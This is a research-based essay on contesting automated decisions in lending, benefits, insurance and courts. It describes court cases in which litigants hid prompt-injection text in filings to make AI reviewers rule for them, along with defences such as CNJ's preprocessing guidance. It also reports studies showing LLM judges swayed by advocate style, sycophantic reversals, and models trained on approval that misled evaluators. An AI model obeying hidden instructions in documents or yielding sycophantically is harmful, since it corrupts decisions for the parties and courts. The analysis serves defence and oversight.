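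Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, show the difference with a model trained on a standard German dataset of 1,000 borrowers. It refused one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. A larger loan should not be safer, so the model must be wrong somewhere, but the applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the mistake was the refusal at 1,344 or the acceptance at 1,382. The model was also less accurate overall than approving everyone would have been (68 per cent of test cases against about 70 per cent), though this particular refusal might still have been correct.

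Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision-makers by their own standards. One is disagreement between equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a lender could easily have got a different model that performs just as well. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 accept. Either the 70 or the 30 must be wrong, depending on whether the applicant's details justify a loan, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this person.

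Disagreement among the models is a strong reason to review the refusal but a weaker reason to reverse it, because the 30 models that said yes may be wrong. Agreement is also weak evidence that a decision is correct, since 100 models trained on the same flawed data can all make the same mistake.

Applicants can also show that an input was wrong. A lender might have attached a court judgment to the wrong person because two people share a name. If the applicant proves this and the model accepts the corrected details, the lender can hardly stand by the refusal without doubting its own model. A counterfactual explanation, which tells applicants what would have changed the decision, may expose such an error by luck. Huang and Grote imagine a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She can discover the error if the bank tells her what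 ratio would have been low enough, because she can work out that hers already is, but not if it tells her only that a larger deposit would have been enough. Showing her the file would be a simpler and more reliable way to reveal the error.

The remaining kind is a fact that the system did not use but that outweighs the ones it did. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce early drafts and a version history. The flag may have been reasonable based on the essay alone, but the school should now reach a different conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model makes no more mistakes on average when it uses extra evidence. But the school has no model that can weigh a version history, so somebody has to read it and decide how much it proves.

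Counterfactuals are more useful for exposing forbidden reasons. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder whom employers turned down for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests. If a better score would have got him an interview, that is the first step in a discrimination claim. He would still have to show that his illness lowered the score and had little to do with how well he could work. A candidate who learns that being white would have got them an interview has much less to prove.

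Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals than Freiesleben and colleagues, partly because they ask only whether the evidence should trigger a review, not whether it should reverse the decision. They still find serious problems. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not change the decision. Testing every combination of three characteristics takes seven tests, and ten characteristics take 1,023, even if each has only two possible values.

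Some appellants don't get even a weak explanation, and the evidence of this from real deployments is strong. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed 43 disputes and found organisations using trade secrecy to keep people from examining the systems that affected them. Idaho claimed its formula for setting Medicaid budgets as a trade secret. People whose care the state had cut argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a court order requiring the state to replace the formula. When Pi and colleagues wrote, 14 years into the dispute, the state had still not fully complied. Secrecy also initially kept teachers in Houston from reviewing the model that scored their work.

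Pi and colleagues drew their cases from well-publicised disputes, so the study can't show how common this is. It is unlikely to include people who never find out that software was involved or who can't get a lawyer. The platforms that send no file to the out-of-court bodies leave users in much the same position.

### Records, inputs and rewards

A reviewer needs a record that the organisation made at the time of the decision and cannot change afterwards. It should contain the facts the system used and where they came from, the system's version and settings, its output, and any estimate it gave to an official. Without this record, the organisation can come up with a better reason once the appeal arrives. It may also have replaced the system by then, leaving no way to find out why the old one made the decision.

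Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that US agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" as part of the official record that courts review. It would document each AI system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Caputo would also treat some updates to a system as changes to the rule it applies, so an agency would have to follow a formal process before making them. The dossier would describe the system as a whole, so an appellant would also need the record of their own case.

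An LLM's written reasoning can be misleading, so the record must also contain enough information for a reviewer to rerun the case with one detail changed, such as a sentence about the person's religion. LLMs can give different answers to the same question, so the reviewer may need many runs to tell whether that detail affected the decision or the answer changed by chance.

Disclosing the inputs is the easiest of these safeguards to justify. People can often spot errors about their own lives immediately, and showing them their own data does not reveal the formula, so trade secrecy is a weak objection. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the EU's data protection law already gives people much of what they need, including their data and a chance to add facts that the system ignored. This interpretation is not settled law, and Article 22 remains an obstacle because it covers only "solely" automated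 decisions.

Huang and Grote propose letting appellants put a limited number of "what if" questions to the system, with help from a caseworker. Appellants could then choose which explanations to ask for, and a good caseworker would know which questions had exposed errors in earlier cases. The limit is needed because unrestricted access could let people copy the model or extract private information from it. Some people would also use the answers to game the system, and those who are already better off would probably do so most successfully. Paying caseworkers would also use up part of the savings that led the organisation to automate.

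None of this helps people who never appeal. To protect them, an agency has to keep appeal outcomes out of the score it uses to train or choose its software, because rewarding a lack of reversals counts every unappealed refusal as correct. The agency should still study every reversal and fix whatever caused it.

Valdrighi and colleagues offer one way to train a model without that assumption. They give each missing outcome a range of possible values and choose the model that performs best under the worst of those values. In a simulated lending market, their method performed almost as well as training on every outcome. But an agency that knows nothing about its unappealed refusals would have to allow for anywhere from none to all of them being wrong, and that range is too wide to be much use.

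An agency could also estimate the errors in each group by dividing the group's reversals by its appeal rate, but it would need the appeal rate among people it wrongly refused, which it can't learn from appeals alone. In the example of the two groups, the method gives the right answer, since 200 divided by 0.20 and 10 divided by 0.01 are both 1,000. But a single extra reversal in the second group would raise that group's estimate by 100 errors. To find out how many mistakes its system makes in that group, the agency has to re-examine some of the refusals that nobody appealed.

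## Can an AI reviewer be tricked or talked round?

Some people now write their court filings for the software that might read them as well as for the judge. In July 2026 Matthew Elliott, who was suing a medical group in Connecticut without a lawyer, filed motions containing text that a computer could read but a person could hardly see. The text asked any AI system reviewing the motions to side with him, a technique called prompt injection. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, someone working for the court found the text after noticing unusual white space in the motions.

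On 6 August, in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Judge Walter Spader sanctioned the plaintiff for hiding text in a filing to influence any AI that reviewed it. The text had no effect because the court does not use AI to review filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, describe the ruling as apparently the first American decision of its kind. Spader compared the text to an ex parte communication, in which one side addresses the judge in secret and the other side has no chance to answer. Berman (2026), in *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*, notes that Spader welcomed honest use of AI. Spader had used one AI tool to translate a Brazilian ruling for the decision and another to check its citations.

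Elliott called the hidden text an audit to check whether anyone was reading the motions, since some of the court's orders had consisted only of the word "DENIED". Spader did not believe this explanation, and found it stunning that Elliott had kept hiding messages after receiving notice of the hearing. The lawsuit continues, but Elliott must now file everything on paper. Elliott told 404 Media that this might not solve the problem, because the courthouse may scan the paper and the scan could still contain text too faint for a person to notice.

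Many courts in Brazil use AI to read filings. In one case at the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, the regional labour court in Bahia, a motorcycle courier appealed after losing a claim for overtime. Galileu, an AI tool that helps labour courts across the country manage cases, flagged something odd in the appeal, and staff then found a hidden instruction to grant everything the courier had asked for. The court fined the courier's lawyer 10 per cent of the value of the claim plus R$30,000, and referred the lawyer to the bar association, the federal police and federal prosecutors. The judge who wrote the ruling wanted to fine the courier too, but two colleagues disagreed because the courier had played no part in hiding the instruction.

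The court then ignored the hidden text, decided the appeal on the evidence and awarded the courier overtime. If it had dismissed the appeal to punish the lawyer's misconduct, the courier would have lost money that the employer owed.

Other Brazilian courts have imposed similar penalties. In May a labour court in Pará fined two lawyers 10 per cent of the claim, or about R$84,250 according to OAB/MT, the Mato Grosso branch of the Brazilian bar association. In June a state judge in Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos*, 2026). The Supreme Court's first case came in September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado* (Macia, 2026) reports that the lawyer admitted the attempt and blamed "anguish", and that Justice Cristiano Zanin denied using AI to prepare votes. Days later Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined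 a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection in a case about the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's government buildings (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026).

Fines and bar referrals probably deter lawyers, who could lose their licences. They are less of a threat to people with no lawyer and no money, who file many of the appeals against benefit refusals.

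### Why a document can act as an instruction

A conventional benefits calculator treats whatever is entered in the income box as income. An LLM, by contrast, receives the agency's instructions and the appellant's documents as one stream of text, and has to work out from context which parts to follow and which to assess. Developers can train a model to favour the agency's instructions, but this only makes the right behaviour more likely. Bush and Gray note that nothing inside the model reliably stops a document from influencing it as an instruction would.

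Claims and commands are especially hard to tell apart in appeals, because every appeal asks its reader to do something. The reviewer has to seriously consider the claim that a decision should be reversed without treating it as an instruction to reverse it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the courts, issued guidance in June. Its *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) distinguishes attempts to make a system reveal protected information from attempts to change how it behaves. A simple filter can catch many leaks, since the court knows in advance which information it must protect. Changed behaviour is harder to catch, because an AI summary might leave out the opposing side's best argument or give a weak argument too much space and still read as neutral.

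The court cases are little guide to how often hidden instructions work, because every case on record is an attempt that somebody caught. A successful attempt might produce a plausible ruling that nobody complains about. Galileu's alert in Bahia shows that software can detect an attempt, but not how many it misses. When 404 Media uploaded Elliott's motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision, ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. Asked afterwards about hidden instructions, it replied that it had noticed and ignored them. That is mildly reassuring, but it is one test of one document, and Elliott's hidden text was crude.

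The technique can hurt appellants too. Spader warned lawyers that anything the other side hands over, including a witness statement or an expert report, could contain hidden text. Someone without a lawyer who gives an insurer's case file to a chatbot and asks whether to appeal faces the same risk, and is much less likely to check for hidden text.

### Measuring how easily a model is persuaded

Hidden instructions are clearly improper, but persuasion is harder to deal with because a fair reviewer has to be open to it. Hearing an appellant is pointless if nothing they say can change the result. Still, the result should depend on the strength of the case, not on which chatbot wrote the appeal.

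Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, extend a study they first released in April 2026. They took 15 real appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the judges had disagreed, assuming that competent lawyers could defend either side. Four LLMs (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty set-ups acted as judges, some of them the same model with more or less time to reason. They included versions of every advocate except GPT-4o. Each judge read the facts and one argument from each side, always by different advocates, and named a winner. The main experiment had 24,000 trials.

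Chance decided which advocate argued which side, so a judge that responded only to the facts and the law should let each advocate win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as the distance from that even split:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate wins, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25. The highest possible value of p is 0.5, when one advocate wins every trial.

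All 20 set-ups favoured some advocates over others. On average, the stronger advocate in a pair won 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest 63 to 91 per cent of the time, and this pair was usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. If two people in a dispute were equally in the right, the one with the older chatbot could therefore expect to lose most of the time.

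The researchers also ran two smaller sets of trials. In one, they repeated the contests between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed. In the other, a model decided a case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading a single argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite result. The table gives figures for six of the 20 set-ups.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result changes when the order is reversed | Changes its answer after a one-sided argument | Same, when also shown its own first answer |
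|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro after the first column) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, with reasoning | 87% | 24% | 74% | 46% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

A low persuadability score can mislead, because a judge that chose at random would get a perfect score of zero. GPT-5-nano looks like the most independent of the six judges in the first column, but reversing the order changed its answer more than half the time, and one-sided arguments usually persuaded it. Its low score seems to come mainly from failing to distinguish the better advocate from the worse one.

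Gemini's 11 per cent may be little more than ordinary inconsistency. It departed from its usual answer in 8 to 11 per cent of trials when given the same facts repeatedly without any arguments. Claude Sonnet did so in only 3 to 5 per cent, so the order of the arguments seems to have affected it. Some models also consistently favoured one position in the listing order. Mistral Small, for instance, chose the party listed first only 35 per cent of the time.

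The one-sided trials are closer to many benefit appeals than the two-sided ones. An agency that has refused a claim often adds nothing when the person appeals, so the reviewer sees only the file and the appellant's argument. DeepSeek changed its answer in about three quarters of the one-sided trials, whichever side it had first chosen. An agency that used such a model to review difficult cases would often reverse its decision for appellants who used a good LLM to argue their case, but not correct the same mistakes for people who wrote a few plain lines.

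Claude's result in the last column matters for how an agency sets up its software. When the prompt included the model's first answer followed by a user's argument against it, Claude gave way five times as often as when it read the same argument without that answer. Suttle and Lillis connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of LLMs to agree with the person they are talking to. GPT-5.1 gave way slightly less often when its first answer was included. Nobody can say which answers were right, because real judges had split on these cases. Still, the outcome of an appeal should not depend on whether the software can see its earlier refusal.

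These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a typical caseload, because in an easy case a competent model should reach the same answer whatever the advocates write. The models in the main experiment were also released in 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since replaced them with more capable ones. The large commercial models were much harder to sway with a one-sided argument than the small ones, so newer models may well do better, but an agency can't assume they will. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before the researchers had finished, and they had to repeat some trials with its successor. An agency would have to repeat its own tests every time a supplier replaced the model behind its appeals.

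Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, and a good advocate can sway people too. Their study therefore can't show that an AI reviewer is more persuadable than the official it would replace.

### Were the models responding to substance or style?

A judge may be right to prefer the better advocate if that advocate found a legal point the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tried to separate this from mere fluency by having the same model argue against itself. One version was given the facts and a summary of the lawyers' arguments in the real case, and the other was given only the facts. If only style mattered, the summary should have made no difference. The version with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51 and 68 per cent.

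So substance had some effect, although it was small and only one of the eight results was clear on its own. The effect was larger for GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, which suggests that the summary supplied points GPT-4o would not have found without it. Differences between countries are a second, weaker sign that substance mattered. Most judges were more sensitive to the choice of advocate in American cases than in Irish ones. LLMs are thought to know American law better, and a judge that responded only to style would have no obvious reason to respond differently to the two countries' cases.

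The LLM judges' preferences only partly matched those of human readers. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments and picked the one in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. Both preferred GPT-5.1 overall, as the LLM judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, whereas the LLM judges consistently found it the least persuasive, so the LLM judges must have been reacting to something the graduates did not notice or did not value. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed on only 100 of the 180 pairs, and two people choosing at random would have agreed on about 90.

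Even the number of points in an argument made a difference. The side that made more separate points won 55 to 59 per cent of the time with all four Qwen set-ups, but only 43 to 45 per cent of the time with Gemini 3 Pro. Padding an appeal could therefore help or hurt, depending on the AI reviewer, and the appellant would usually not know which one the agency had bought.

An appeal channel needs a reviewer that judges the merits of a case regardless of how well it is written, and none of this quite measures that. Testing the reviewer on cases with known answers would get closer. Suppose an agency takes 100 appeals it knows are sound and 100 it knows are unsound, and has each one written both plainly and eloquently. Its AI reviewer grants 80 of the sound appeals and 20 of the unsound ones when they are plain, and 95 and 60 when they are eloquent. Eloquence has helped people with good cases,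 but the gap between good and bad cases has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 35. The agency could also change one decisive fact in an appeal, such as the date someone lost their job, and leave every other word alone. A good reviewer should change its decision when the decisive fact changes and keep it when only the style does.

### Invented authorities and forged documents

An argument can also seem stronger by citing an authority that does not exist. In the study, arguments that opened with a precedent did better on average than those that opened with the wording of the law, though the pattern was reversed for Gemini 3 Pro and for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Suttle and Lillis warn against reading the average result as advice, because an advocate can open with a strong precedent only if there is one, and such cases are stronger to begin with. The advocates were told to be honest, so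 the experiment does not show how well an invented precedent would have worked. But the judges could have checked one only against their own memory of the law.

The LLM judges in *Faithful or Fabricated?* tended to rely on labels even when they were wrong. Falsely claiming that a higher body has already settled the point might therefore also help an appeal, although the experiment did not test appeals.

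False citations are already common enough for courts to have rules about them. In a September 2025 notice listed by the law firm Ropes & Gray, the federal judges in Connecticut announced a "no-tolerance policy" for briefs containing invented legal propositions, whether or not AI wrote them. After a debtor without a lawyer kept citing cases that did not exist, another court ordered the debtor to attach a full copy of every authority to future filings, with the relevant passages highlighted. It warned that it would disregard any filing that did not comply.

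Requiring people to attach the text of every case they cite makes them do the checking, and they will find out if a case doesn't exist. But it also makes filings longer, when long filings are already straining some courts, and makes appealing harder for honest people who struggle with legal databases. A reviewer with access to a database can check whether a case exists in seconds. Checking that the case supports the argument takes longer, and an LLM's reading of it needs to be double-checked.

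An invented citation doesn't make the underlying case bad. In May 2026, Justice Schietti of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice criticised a petition that cited nonexistent rulings. Correio da Manhã (2026) reports that he still considered the request for the prisoner's release because the matter was so serious.

Forged evidence, such as the AI-generated medical certificates that people in Brazil submitted with disability claims, can't be checked against a database of cases. Neither a person nor an AI system can reliably judge a certificate by its appearance, because forgers can keep making their forgeries look more convincing. It is safer for the agency to ask the clinic whether it issued the certificate, or to have clinics send their records directly so that the appellant never handles them. The agency can likewise get wage records from the employer or the tax authority, and rent records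 from the landlord.

Checking at the source works only where a source exists. Nobody keeps a record of how far someone can walk before the pain stops them, or of what an official told them on the phone. Sources can also be wrong, as Michigan's database was about Walter Barry. An agency that relies on outside records must show them to the appellant and let the appellant dispute them. If a clinic takes six weeks to answer, the agency should not treat the delay as proof of forgery.

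### How much can the defences do?

The obvious defence against hidden text is to give the AI system only what a person can see on the page. CNJ recommends that separate software prepare each document before the LLM reads it. This software would record where every passage came from and how it looked, pass on the visible text, and set aside anything suspicious. The court would keep the suspicious text and note it in the case file, where both sides could see it.

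That should stop the kind of attempt that Elliott and the Brazilian lawyers made, but it won't stop instructions written in visible text. Hidden text can also be innocent. Bush and Gray point out that scanned documents often contain a hidden text layer that makes them searchable, and that other files contain hidden text for accessibility, so a flag should lead to an inquiry rather than a punishment. An agency that treated every flag as cheating would mistreat blind appellants in particular.

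CNJ also wants software to check the tool's output. If a court uses a tool only to summarise cases, a filter can block any text that grants a request and alert a person. This would catch an instruction that had an obvious effect, but CNJ says it is much less useful against a subtly slanted summary. CNJ gives no figures for how often any of its measures succeeds, and it warns that overly brief tests can create a false sense of security.

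A more ambitious defence is to have one model extract the facts and another, which never sees the appellant's letter, apply the rule to them. CNJ suggests that summaries follow a fixed form, with entries for the main facts, the requests, the disputed points and the remaining uncertainties, each linked to a page in the file. The form would leave no room for flowery language, and a reviewer could check each entry against its source. This defence should work well for questions such as whether someone's income is below a limit. However, the extracting model still reads the raw letter and could be misled by it.

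Reducing an appeal to a form can also remove the argument that ought to win. The Bahia courier lost at first because the judge found the witnesses evenly divided over his hours. On appeal, his side pointed out that the employer's witness had denied that bonuses existed, although the employer's own representative admitted paying them. The appeal court decided that the witness was biased and set the testimony aside, so the courier's account stood. A form that recorded "testimony about hours: divided" would have been accurate, but a model given only that form would have repeated the first judge's mistake.

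Running every case twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, costs little and exposes decisions that depend on the order. The invented agency received 9,880 appeals a month and had staff to decide 4,000. If it used GPT-5.1 and sent every case with conflicting answers to a person, the study's rate of 17 per cent would produce about 1,700 cases, which the staff could manage. GPT-5-nano would produce about 5,700, more than the staff could decide. Ordinary appeals should produce fewer conflicts than the study's cases, which were chosen for their difficulty. But if one side's argument is so well written that it wins in both positions, the two answers agree and the case isn't sent to a person.

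Using several different models helps with quirks they do not share. A panel that included Qwen and Gemini, for example, would have one model biased towards long lists of points and another biased against them. It does not help with a weakness the models share, and voting can make that weakness worse. If three models each favour the more fluent side 70 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least two favour it is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78 per cent. This is a realistic worry because all 20 set-ups in the study leaned towards the stronger advocates.

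The agency therefore gains more from looking at where the models disagree than from counting their votes. Disagreement is a good sign that a case is hard or that something in the filing has affected one model and not another, and either is a reason to have a person decide. That person needs to see the original documents, any text the software set aside, and the source page for each statement in the summary. CNJ warns that without these, human supervision may become a formality, especially in a busy court. Appeals on which every model agrees would still never reach a person, even if the models agreed because of a trick that works on all of them.

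## Does a human reviewer solve the problem?

Sending every appeal to a person helps only if that person can disagree with the software. Reviewers need enough time to read the case and access to the evidence itself as well as any summary. They also need to know the subject well enough to recognise a mistake, and to have the authority to reverse a decision without getting into trouble. They should be independent of whoever made the first decision, so that they are not defending their own work or their manager's. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't make up for missing another. For example, a specialist with plenty of time can't find an error that the file doesn't show, and a clerk who finds an error can't correct it if only a manager may reverse a refusal.

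### Sign-off in 1.2 seconds

The best-known allegation of token human review concerns the American insurer Cigna. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It picks out claims whose diagnosis does not justify the test or treatment under Cigna's policies, and a company doctor signs the refusals. According to internal documents, doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, compared with 20,000 hours if they had spent four minutes on each claim.

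Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that gives both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, and that doctors look at the procedure, diagnosis code, policy and other basic information before they approve a refusal. It adds that its doctors would reverse a refusal if an appeal showed the patient needed the test. Cigna also says PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", in a statement carried by InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*.

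The two sides disagree partly about what question the doctor has to answer. A doctor may be able to confirm in a few seconds that a diagnosis code is not on a list, but cannot decide that quickly whether a particular patient needed a blood test. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of its health plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains that the ruling settled only which claims could go ahead, not whether the allegations are true. Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

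Two named plaintiffs remain. The *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, proposed that arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action continue until March 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for November 2027.

Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, has described how having more time can help a reviewer catch errors. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reports that, while reviewing a request for a newborn who needed an epilepsy evaluation, Day noticed that a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. The error would almost certainly have led to a refusal if Day had not corrected it. She says her managers told her to work faster and threatened to fire her.

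These were all first decisions, but an appeal can be just as hasty. Ziegler's *AI-Generated Denials* describes the case of Carol Clemens, one of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth. According to the lawsuit, Clemens could not walk without help or say more than a few words when the insurer stopped paying for her nursing care. It rejected her appeal a day later. She went home, fell within three days and suffered a severe brain bleed. Clemens alleges that no human expert judged her case. A patient about to lose care needs a quick answer, so speed alone is not suspicious. But Clemens could not tell from the letter whether anyone had read her file. A log of the documents the reviewer opened would have largely answered that question.

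### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Even reviewers with enough time may trust the software too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. People may follow wrong advice, or miss a problem because the software did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. A real product might be wrong less often, and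 radiologists who have used it for months might know its weaknesses.

Warning people about a system's flaws may not be enough either. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. One group got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. Another got advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans, along with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups were equally likely to follow their AI's advice.

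Pay may be part of the reason, because participants earned more if the people they chose performed well. In interviews and workshops, participants also put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. An insurer's reviewer may face the same pressure, so independence matters even when reviewers know the software is biased.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic recent test of legal review, is more encouraging. The researchers worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court on debt cases in which the person sued had not responded. Court staff spend about four minutes on each case. The researchers audited 188 judgments for the creditor and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In another 10 per cent, the court should have awarded less.

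They then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews were done by students who also saw recommendations from an LLM, with quotations from the file. The table shows how often each group was right about the five legal requirements that at least one case failed.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
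| Date of last payment, and whether the creditor sued in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Sum requested matches the original lawsuit | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Across all seven requirements in the study, students with AI were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They caught 17 of the 18 cases in which the court should have reduced the sum, compared with 11 for students working alone. They also caught most of the AI's mistakes, though they sometimes accepted an error that unaided students had avoided. As the last column shows, students with AI scored only one to three points higher than the AI alone, and slightly lower on the last requirement.

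Several conditions favoured the students. They had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, and most of their questions had a factual answer in the file. The AI was also checking a creditor's claim that nobody else had contested, rather than justifying a decision it had made.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers' expertise and the effort required affect whether they correct an AI's errors. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing tasks from their own jobs than for online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. In a military identification task reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and members of the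 public 9.0 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Reversing a refusal often takes more effort than confirming it, because the reviewer has to write new reasons and perhaps explain them to a manager.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

AI advice can make reviewers more accurate overall and still leave wrongly refused people worse off. Suppose people appeal 1,000 refusals made by an AI system, and 100 of them are wrongful. Reviewers working alone uphold 720 of the 900 correct refusals and overturn 80 of the 100 wrongful ones. When they see the system's reasons for refusing, they uphold 855 of the correct refusals but overturn only 40 of the wrongful ones. The number of appeals decided correctly rises from 800 to 895, while the number of wrongly refused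 people who lose their appeals rises from 20 to 60.

| | Reviewer alone | Reviewer sees the AI's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals upheld (of 900) | 720 | 855 |
| Wrongful refusals reversed (of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| All appeals decided correctly | 80% | 89.5% |

The reviewers' overall accuracy would rise by almost ten percentage points, and the agency would pay far fewer bad claims, but half as many wrongly refused people would get their money. Overall accuracy would fall only if more than about 27 per cent of the refusals were wrongful. An agency therefore has to measure accuracy on wrongful refusals separately to know whether its reviewers correct mistakes.

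### When the system explains its own decision

Developers train LLMs partly on human approval, which rewards answers that look right even when they are wrong. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested how this affects the people who check the answers. They gave evaluators three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After this training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, although it had not become better at the tasks and nobody had instructed it to deceive them. They accepted wrong answers 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programming tasks.

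Current models are right far more often than those were. But they still make mistakes, and the finding concerns wrong answers, which appeals exist to catch. Research on persuasion adds to the concern. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive about politics also tended to make their claims less accurate. A benefits reviewer, however, can check claims against a file, which most people arguing with a chatbot about politics cannot do.

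Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on how easily the reviewer can check it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task unaided. The Los Angeles tool follows this principle. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant pages, and an LLM copies out the passages that bear on the answer. The software then looks for each passage in the original file and discards any it can't find. The LLM writes its recommendation only after this check, so a reviewer should never see an invented quotation.

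Accurate quotations can still mislead a reviewer if the tool leaves out a relevant page. The average file in the study had about 55 pages, and the tool retrieved four or ten of them for each question. It rarely missed a relevant page in early tests, but if it did miss one, every quotation would still match the file and the reviewer would have no reason to look further. The risk is greater when the same system made the first decision. If it refused a claim because it overlooked a doctor's letter, its summary for the reviewer will probably omit the letter too.

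In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that AI summaries may give insurers' medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and that insurers may press reviewers to follow the software. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary or a recommendation to refuse.

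### Can a rule requiring human review do harm?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that such rules can make matters worse. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they give people a job that the evidence suggests they can't do well. The policies also make faulty systems easier to adopt, because having a person involved reassures the public and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the staff who operate it. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm.

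Walter (2023) likewise recommends human monitors only for uses where someone has shown that they prevent harm. Caputo proposes that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards. This would put more weight on testing the whole system than on having a person sign off on each case.

The evidence that Green and Walter want can be hard to produce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the EU's rules expect human overseers to protect fundamental rights as well as accuracy. A test can show whether a reviewer noticed a wrong date, but people may disagree about whether a hiring decision was fair, so there may be no agreed answer to score the reviewer against.

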